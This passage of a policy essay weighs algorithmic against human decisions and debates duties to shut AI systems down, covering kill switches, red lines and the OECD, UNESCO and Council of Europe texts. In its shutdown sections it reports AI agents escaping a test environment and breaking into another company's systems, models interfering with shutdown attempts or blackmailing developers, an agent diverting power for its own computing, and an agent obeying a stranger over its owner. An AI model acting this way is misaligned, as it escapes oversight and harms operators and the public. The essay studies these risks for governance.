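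Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, later combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The two did about equally well in the rest, around half. The case for formulas therefore rests more on their low cost and how rarely they do worse than experts than on large, consistent gains in accuracy. The result covers only outcomes that researchers could later check.

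Bail is a harder test, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges. They used records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013, whose cases were assigned to judges more or less by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their behaviour was known. A model then chose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. Its choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' own.

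A simulation extended the comparison to all defendants. At the judges' existing jailing rate, the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.8%, or it could have jailed 42% fewer people with no more failures to appear. It could have done so while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released did not return. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges and found that it predicted better than the judges did. They concluded that judges respond to "noise", such as passing impressions unrelated to risk.

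The large figures come from a simulation, which has to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The comparison between strict and lenient judges needs fewer assumptions and gives a result in the same direction, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The most recent evidence comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of doctors. It works through a case in steps, deciding what to ask, which tests to order and when the results call for more (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test, in which a second language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals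 a fact only when the doctor or the system asks for it.

Microsoft's diagnostic system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and general physicians were right on 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The system's tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases.

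The physicians worked alone with reference materials, whereas a hospital would normally send cases like these to specialists or a team, whom the study did not test. The emergency cases are more ordinary and come closer to a fair comparison, but all the exchanges were in writing, so no doctor could see or examine a patient. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the researchers chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that the Gatekeeper could make up a finding when the file had none. Clinicians rechecked 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13, so the answer key contained errors. The study did not measure whether treatment was safe or whether patients recovered, but Microsoft plans to study this with a Boston hospital.

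Another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and that same hospital, partly fills the gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some using real emergency patients' records. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that a general physician working alone is the safer diagnostician. They provide much less evidence about doctors who use the same model.

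### Cost, delay and consistency

Human decisions are slow, which matters a great deal to people who cannot pay the rent until a ruling arrives. Nevada planned to have a language model draft rulings on contested unemployment claims, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it.

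The Nevada plan also shows why it is difficult to have both speed and a human decision. A referee who reads the hearing transcript and reaches her own view will need much of the original three hours, while one who finishes in five minutes has probably checked little more than whether the draft looks sensible. The agency would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the draft, which would give referees a reason to agree.

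Sending only the difficult cases to people does not remove the problem. Sargeant and colleagues consider lenders that withhold a model's prediction when it is too uncertain and let a loan officer decide. Applicants from groups with thin credit records would go to the officers more often, wait longer and depend more on which officer they got. The arrangement also relies on unaided people doing better on uncertain cases, an assumption the researchers find is often unwarranted. They would rather show the officer the prediction with a warning attached than have the machine decide.

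People are also inconsistent. Mullainathan, a co-author of the bail study, describes courts in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. Huq points to a natural experiment in the United States, where federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and a defendant assigned a harsh judge could get six months more. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. This is good evidence that discretion leads to unequal treatment, but uniform sentences may still be too harsh, and someone who thought the guidelines too severe could welcome lenient judges even if they made sentences less uniform.

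A right that people must claim adds another inequality. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. He gives no figures, but the expectation is reasonable, since an appeal takes time, confidence and often a lawyer. Appeals against human officials have the same problem, and people don't treat it as a reason to abolish courts of appeal. Still, review on request is a poor way to find a system's errors, because the people who request it are unrepresentative. An agency could instead review every refusal automatically, or a random sample of them, though this brings back the cost.

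### The replies

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection holds where there is no correct answer for a model to predict. A judge passing sentence is partly deciding how much blame an offender deserves, and a lower rate of reoffending cannot show that she chose justly. The objection also holds where the decision assigns guilt, for the reason given in the laptop example. It largely fails for diagnosis, because the patient wants to know what is wrong with her and a doctor's moral sensitivity does not make a mistaken answer more useful. What to do about the illness is a separate question, but that choice belongs more to the patient than to the doctor or the machine.

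Some critics accept that models make fewer errors but object that the errors fall on the same people. Suppose three banks each employ loan officers who wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 good applicants, about one will be refused by all three. If the banks all adopt the same model and it wrongly refuses only 5%, each bank's error rate halves, but the same 50 people cannot borrow from any of them.

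Loan officers' mistakes are less independent than the example assumes, because officers often share the same prejudices. A shared model is also easier to correct. Huq notes that an agency can reduce a model's bias centrally, whereas it would have to change officials' habits one by one. But someone has to notice the error first, and the 50 people have no way of knowing about each other. The reply therefore succeeds for credit, hiring and benefits, where a wrong refusal can follow a person from one institution to the next. It supports some independent second route, which could be a loan officer or a lender that uses a different model.

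A model may also predict the wrong thing very well. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used American system for choosing patients who needed extra care. The system predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, and its predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

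This is a serious problem for a right to a well-calibrated decision if "calibrated" is meant only in the statistical sense, since the system would have passed. It is a weaker argument for a human decision in each case, because people had chosen the wrong target and a nurse reviewing one patient's score could hardly have seen the pattern. The researchers found it by examining thousands of records, as Huq would recommend, and the remedy was to predict illness instead. Where no good target exists, as Huq accepts may be true of teaching quality, the reply does favour leaving the decision to people.

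Bail falls between these cases. New York told its judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and on that question the evidence favours the model. But a defendant who is jailed may also lose his job or custody of his children, and a score that predicts missed court dates leaves this out. A legislature could fix in advance how much risk justifies detention, so that the model would make the prediction and legislators would decide how to weigh the harm of errors. The case for a judge is strongest when the legislature did not foresee a defendant's circumstances.

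## Should institutions be obliged to shut AI systems down? The arguments on both sides

The right to a human decision protects one person at a time, whereas a shutdown affects everyone who uses the system. The arguments over a duty to shut systems down are therefore less about respect for the individual and mostly about the harm that may come from keeping a system running or suddenly stopping it.

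### Why a duty

The Universal Guidelines derive the termination obligation from accountability, and their memorandum calls it the "ultimate statement of accountability" for an AI system. Under this obligation, whoever starts a system must remain able to shut it down, and must do so once they can no longer control it.

Accountability alone doesn't quite establish a duty to shut AI systems down. A company can answer for a runaway system by paying for the damage, and if money could repair everything, strict liability might be enough, because the company would stop the system whenever stopping cost less than paying. The case for a duty also needs the premise that some harm is beyond repair. Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, warns of "potentially irreversible damages to humanity". The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks people may not get the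 chance to learn from their mistakes with AI as they did with earlier technologies. Both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits on AI.

If an AI system could cause irreversible harm, wrongly leaving it running can be worse than wrongly stopping it. An operator who stops a harmless chatbot can restart it the next morning, but one who lets a dangerous system run may be unable to undo the damage, so it makes sense to stop a system on evidence well short of proof. This reasoning works best for systems that nobody relies on from hour to hour. If a hospital relies on one, stopping it could also cause irreversible harm.

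Advocates also doubt that institutions will shut systems down in time if they can decide case by case. Stopping costs the operator money at once, whereas the harm is uncertain and often falls on somebody else, so waiting another day can always look cheaper. Perez similarly argues that the party that profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it, and in about four-fifths of the AI incidents he studied, nobody interrupted the system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, add that commercial incentives push companies to put advances ahead of safeguards. A duty that also bound competitors would make stopping cheaper, because a company that stopped would be less likely to lose customers to a rival that had not.

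"Always" is too strong, since Amazon scrapped its biased recruiting software without any such duty, though the software was only an experiment. A duty also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop. Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Practice and prompting may matter as much as obligation. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

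### From stopping a system to not building it

Under the Guidelines, the duty to terminate begins only after people have lost control. Later advocates wanted limits that would apply sooner. On 22 September 2025 the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley had convened it. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) calls for governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. A red line, in the campaign's sense, forbids a use or behaviour of AI under any circumstances, so nobody has to weigh the drawbacks when a case arises.

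One of the campaign's example red lines is a "termination principle", which it credits to the Universal Guidelines. It would prohibit the development of AI systems that people could not immediately terminate if they lost meaningful control. This differs a good deal from the 2018 clause, which sets out when an institution must stop a system. The campaign also paraphrases that clause loosely, as a duty to shut down a system when meaningful human control "can no longer be ensured". This wording is closer to the October 2018 draft, which applied once an institution foresaw losing control, than to the text the coalition adopted.

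The Global Call has support from inside the industry, which the Guidelines lacked. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, as well as Marc Rotenberg. But they signed as individuals, and signing does not commit them to the termination principle, because the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

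The organisers point to arms control as proof that governments can agree on such things. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This is a fair reply to people who think rivals never cooperate, but it helps less with verification. Inspectors can count and weigh shells, but to enforce the termination principle they would have to judge, before anything went wrong, whether a developer could stop a system that was trying to escape. A developer can show that it can switch off its own servers, but it is harder to show that no copy could run anywhere else.

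In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He called on the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines, with independent verification of safety instead of companies' own reports. His test is less vague than loss of control because investigators can establish whether such an event happened. It still requires something to go wrong first, though perhaps in a laboratory. By then the campaign's deadline was four months away, governments had reached no agreement, and the Council had no power to bind states.

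### Unclear triggers

The demand for shutdown powers has spread to legislatures. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want "kill switches" but have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They acknowledge that the public is worried, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

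The termination clause is also unclear about timing, because it has no test for when control has been lost. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step would justify a shutdown, so it is hard to say when the duty would begin. Measurement can help. In a study he cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened, but such a monitor only catches failures that somebody has thought to look for.

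A precise trigger also leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee, so other industries sometimes accept a vague one. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and it was still the last of the world's main regulators to act. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium" because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Unlike the grounding, which followed two crashes of the same model, the drilling ban covered rigs with no known fault. A shutdown duty can probably tolerate some uncertainty about what has gone wrong if there is evidence against the particular system.

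In June 2026 a US order against foreign use of two Anthropic models led the company to withdraw them from everyone. In response, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a proper shutdown decision needs a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest it and independent checks. These take time that an emergency may not allow. Agencies that can ground aircraft or close mines usually act first, and courts review the order afterward. The same sequence would meet most of Krikorian's demands if the threshold were set beforehand.

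### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A developer under a duty to terminate such a model could delete its own copies and take down the download page, but every other copy would keep running. The people running those copies could shut them down, but someone using one for fraud would be the least likely to do so.

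The termination principle deals with this problem, but it is very restrictive. If developers may not build systems that they could not immediately terminate, they arguably may not publish the weights of any capable model. The Global Call's organisers don't draw that conclusion, and the signatories include Z.ai, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. The organisers could reply that whoever runs a copy must be able to stop it. Developers could then still publish weights, but the principle would not prevent the misuse.

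An AI agent may be hard to stop even if its model never leaves the developer's servers. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains why in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. An agent combines a language model with a "harness", a small program that gives the model memory and carries out its instructions. If OpenAI cuts the connection to its model, the harness can switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code spread over several computers, so Nguyen believes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

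That is true of an agent that is loose on the internet, or one whose owner does not want it to stop, but most businesses know where their agents run and which accounts they use. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that stopping a system in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy". A duty to recall contaminated food is useful even though customers have already eaten some of it, and a duty to shut down AI systems could likewise be useful without reaching every copy, although it should not be treated as a guarantee.

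### People who rely on the system

A shutdown can hurt people who had nothing to do with the fault. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that it could disrupt business operations overnight, and that using a kill switch too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, adds that large companies can afford to invest in many models, whereas small ones tend to depend on the same few. The risk is greater for power grids and financial systems, which are so interconnected that a sudden stop in one place can spread, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out. A hospital might cope for a day without the AI that schedules its nurses, but perhaps not for an hour without AI that monitors its patients.

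These are forecasts, but the drilling ban provides some actual figures. According to a law review article that Perez cites, the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Rigs left the region, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill must have eliminated jobs too, so the ban may not explain all of this. Still, the episode suggests that the harm from a stop can continue after the stop ends, which weakens the assumption that a mistaken shutdown is easy to reverse.

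Narrower interventions can reduce the disruption that a shutdown causes. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intervention can be narrow or broad at any point where it is applied. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network provider can block one address or many. The paper recommends finding the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, which requires knowing where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant mechanism and how to check that the measure worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once.

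The termination clause in the Guidelines makes no such distinctions. It would require a hospital to shut down a patient monitor that nobody could control, even at night with too few nurses on duty. A better duty would also require the hospital to keep a fallback ready, so that shutting the monitor down was never more dangerous than leaving it on.

### Sabotage and politics

An emergency stop also gives attackers a target. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. AI agents can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that wiped its files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off on the instructions of a stranger who had adopted the owner's display name.

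Engineers can deal with much of the risk of sabotage. Perez recommends that a separate mechanism, which the agent cannot alter, should check who issued a stop command and whether that person was authorized to do so. Banks already check payment orders in a similar way. The risk of sabotage is therefore an added drawback of having a switch, but probably not a reason to go without one.

Political misuse is harder to prevent because the person who misuses the switch may be entitled to use it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the June order was plausible but the facts were unclear. The government cited national security but disclosed no specific finding. It had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a military contract.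 According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist the company, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech. This doesn't show that the June order was also retaliation, but it gives companies a reason to worry about who can order a shutdown.

Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, written for British businesses, treats the June withdrawal as a warning about relying on technology that a foreign government can cut off with a letter. It also explains that systems on a company's own premises are harder to shut down remotely. A company that fears a shutdown therefore has a reason to move to software that nobody else can stop, so a government that uses its shutdown power freely may lose some of it.

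The political objection applies to a government's power over other people's systems. Requiring an institution to stop its own system gives nobody else power over it, at least until someone has to enforce the duty. But many advocates want more than that. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It calls for governments to have their own switches, and possibly for an international one. A switch that works faster and more widely also lets its holder do more damage by misusing it.

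### Too late to perform

An institution can act on a duty that begins when control is lost only if it knows it has lost control. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then OpenAI could hardly have known that it had a duty to terminate anything. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites the same four-day delay as a reason to make kill switches mandatory. But a switch would not have helped much while nobody knew which system to switch off.

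The usual last resort for shutting down an AI system is to cut its electricity. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could do this quickly within the law, even in a favourable case where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies refused to act, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup generators might also keep the system running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

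Shutting a system down may also fail to undo the harm. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent would not restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover. In tests, models have also sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, although Perez points out that these experiments show only that this can happen, not that it is common.

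The lateness objection is probably the strongest one against the clause as the coalition wrote it in 2018, because it applies to the cases the clause was meant for. It is much weaker against a duty to prepare, because an institution can test its stopping procedure, list the accounts its agents use and arrange a fallback while it still has full control.

### Perez's reply

Perez's article covers most of these difficulties, but he does not take them as reasons to give up on shutdown. He thinks many of them come from imagining shutdown as a button, when it is an institutional practice that needs rules about authority, evidence and responsibility as well as a working device. He organises these rules around four questions.

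Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to buy stock, and it starts placing orders that nobody wants. The retailer can cut off the agent's access to the payment account or shut down the server that runs its program. The company that supplies the model can stop answering the agent's requests. Somebody could also withhold the chips or cut the power. None of these steps cancels orders the agent has already placed. Who may stop the agent is a separate question, because the warehouse worker who notices the strange deliveries may have no right to touch the software. The retailer must also decide how much evidence justifies stopping the agent, perhaps one absurd order or a week of slightly odd ones. It must decide whose knowledge counts too, since the supplier who receives the orders may see the problem first but have no way to make anyone listen.

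Perez compares how four technologies answer these questions.

| | What can people interrupt? | Who may stop it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard that anyone can see | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | The plant, in a set order, since an abrupt stop is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds that standards and licences fix in advance | That of certified experts and officials |
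| Railway | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Rulebook triggers for each role | That of passengers and staff |
| Networked AI agents | Only part of the system at any one point | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, which the system may distort | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

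Even an escalator's stop button requires some thought from the institution that runs it. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

A chemical plant is harder to stop because its running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Operators must shut it down in sequence to avoid an explosion or a toxic release. They must also interpret their instruments correctly. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, staff blamed alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and a gas release killed four workers. California's rules for oil refineries try to connect the people who see a danger with those who can act on it, by allowing any employee to recommend a shutdown and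 the qualified operator in charge to order one.

On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway therefore required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal came, treat its absence as a danger signal. Modern passenger alarms need coordination too, because between stations they alert the driver without stopping the train. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that it had been received.

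AI agents combine these difficulties. Shutting them down may require following a sequence, as with a plant, and involve several organisations, as with a railway. Perez adds two difficulties that the older technologies lack: no single party has the means or the authority to stop the whole system, and the system may resist being stopped.

He therefore wants the law to require every company that controls part of an agentic system to remain able to stop that part, and to stop it when ordered. Public authorities would gain emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure and access to the evidence they need. He adds a second layer of redundancy and repair for when a stop fails.

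This answers the lateness objection better than the termination clause does, because the companies would have to be ready before anyone lost control. It also responds practically to Klaassen and Frazier, whose questions overlap with his. But the refinery and chemical plant rules he uses as examples mostly followed explosions and poisonings. People who want a shutdown duty because some AI harm may be irreversible cannot rely on learning from disasters.

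One proposal he discusses would restore something like the railway's rule about silence by building controls into AI chips so that they work only while someone regularly renews their authorisation. Without renewal the chips would stop, so the operator would no longer decide whether it was time to shut down. An escaped agent would also stop running on any such chip once the authorisation lapsed. But the official or manufacturer who grants renewals could shut down the chips of a hospital or a political opponent by doing nothing. Perez accepts that the proposal's effectiveness depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

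## The governments' middle position: control "as appropriate"

Governments have not adopted either provision of the Universal Guidelines as written. Since 2019 most of them have endorsed a milder position, under which people should be able to oversee AI systems, challenge their outputs and stop them if necessary, with stricter precautions where the risk is greater. Individuals rarely get a right to a human decision, and the organisation running a system, or the state, usually decides when to stop it. Almost every text includes the phrase "as appropriate" or something close to it.

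The texts still differ a good deal. UNESCO's position on human decisions is quite close to the coalition's. The OECD's principles allow for stopping a system in more situations than the termination obligation covers, but they require less of whoever runs it.

### The OECD principles before and after 2024

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Ministers revised the OECD text in May 2024, and three of the changes concern human decisions and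 shutdown.

The first change was to principle 1.2(b), on the safeguards that "AI actors" (the organisations and people with an active role in a system's lifecycle) should put in place. The principle's example of such a safeguard was "capacity for human determination" in 2019 and became "capacity for human agency and oversight" in 2024. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, consider the amendments to this principle substantial and those to the other existing provisions minor.

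Human oversight, unlike human determination, does not require a person to decide anyone's case. The change makes little practical difference, because even in 2019 the OECD principles mentioned human determination only as an example of a safeguard and gave nobody a right to it. But the phrase was their closest link to the right to human determination, and it now survives only in the G20's version, which leaders welcomed five years before the OECD's revision.

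In a report prepared for the ministers, the OECD (2024) argued that AI actors need robust safeguards throughout a system's life because people may use increasingly sophisticated systems for purposes their designers never intended, or misuse them deliberately or by accident. This explains why the new wording mentions misuse, and perhaps why the drafters wanted a word for continuous supervision. The report gives no reason for dropping "determination".

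Under the 2019 wording of Principle 1.3, people adversely affected by an AI system were to be able to challenge the outcome based on "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Under the 2024 wording, AI actors should give plain information to help people understand an output, but only "where feasible and useful". They should also give people who have suffered from an output enough information to challenge it, but this information no longer has to be plain. (Giardini and Fritz describe this change the wrong way round.) The difference may not matter much, since people arguably can't use information they don't understand to challenge an outcome. The OECD doesn't specify in either version who should hear the challenge, so a company could let another program do it.

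The clause on stopping systems, principle 1.4(b), is new. The 2019 principle on safety dealt with robustness, record-keeping and risk management, and did not mention overriding a system or switching it off. The OECD's report attributes the addition to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a fear that also motivated the termination obligation. Loss of control was a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023.

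The ministers nevertheless chose a different trigger. They called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The coalition's trigger applies only when human control is no longer possible. The OECD's is broader, because it includes systems that are still fully under their operators' control, and earlier, because a risk of harm is enough.

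The OECD demands much less once the trigger is met. It must be possible to decommission the system, but nobody has to do it, and repairing the system is just as acceptable. The clause also doesn't specify who should set up the mechanisms, whereas principle 1.2(b) makes AI actors responsible for installing safeguards. The OECD's report had proposed mechanisms for use "as needed". The ministers kept that phrase, which governs whether anyone has to use a mechanism, and added "as appropriate", which governs whether a mechanism has to exist.

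The ministers also added the word "safely", which improves on the coalition's text because some systems, like Perez's chemical plants, are dangerous to stop abruptly.

### Where UNESCO asks for a final human decision

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, uses nearly the same words as the coalition. It states that "final human determination should apply" where a decision has effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or may involve life and death. This clause covers only that class of serious decisions and is addressed to whoever chooses to use AI for them, whereas the coalition's covers every individual and potentially every decision about them.

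UNESCO adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. "As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, which self-driving cars would presumably need. UNESCO accepts that people may hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, as long as the choice remains theirs and people or legal entities stay responsible for the result.

The limit to irreversible effects is sensible, but it can be hard to apply in advance. A surgeon knows that an amputation is permanent, but a lender whose machine refuses a small loan may not know that the applicant will lose her flat as a result.

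People outside this class can still rely on UNESCO's transparency section, which recommends that individuals have access to the reasons for any decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision". This applies to companies as well as public bodies. It is very close to a right to human review on request, and in one respect it is stronger than the coalition's clause, which does not require the person making the final determination to be free to overrule the machine.

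The two recommendations fit together well, because a person makes the decision where a later review would come too late, and reviews the AI system's decision on request in other cases. Their weakness is their legal status, because UNESCO only recommends that member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

UNESCO's principles list "termination" among the stages of an AI system's life that raise ethical questions, but they contain no equivalent of the termination obligation. The closest provisions are a general recommendation to prevent and eliminate safety risks and a statement that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance.

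### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone furthest in legal form. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. Rotenberg, who helped draft the Universal Guidelines, sat on both committees that prepared the treaty.

Early drafts of the convention, published in June 2022 and February 2023, defined an "AI subject" and gave such people several specific rights, including a right to human review and a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The negotiators removed the definition and the rights in the July 2023 draft and did not restore them.

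The final treaty instead requires states to keep existing protections effective when AI is involved. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) stresses that no provision is intended to create new human rights. Article 15 concerns procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. The Council explains that these safeguards "should, for instance," include human oversight, with a person reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, overseers should have the competence, training and authority they need, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

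An example in an explanatory report carries much less weight than a right in the treaty, because the report is not an authoritative interpretation. Each state also decides whether a system's effect on human rights is significant enough for the safeguards to apply. If a country's law already entitles people to a hearing before an official, the government cannot let AI make that hearing worthless, but the treaty probably doesn't create a right to a hearing where the law offers none.

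Article 16 comes closest to a duty to shut down AI systems. It requires states to assess whether a moratorium, a ban or another measure is needed for uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not require them to impose a ban. Each state decides whether a use is incompatible and whether a milder measure would be enough. The explanatory report recommends that states use bans and moratoria only for unacceptable risks, check first whether the risk can be reduced, and include a procedure for reversing the measure later.

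A ban of this kind would apply to every organisation that uses AI for a particular purpose, such as predicting which asylum seekers are lying, whereas the termination obligation applies to a single system that has escaped control, even if its purpose is harmless.

The treaty is not yet in force. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty's page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories and no other ratification. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including three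 from member states. Fifteen member states have signed.

Published counts of signatories can mislead. A Council of Europe leaflet cites 21 signatories "including all G7 members" and describes a global framework as "in place". Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed individually, but only the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy. Rotenberg's figure of 37 signatories in January 2025 counts the EU's 27 members separately.

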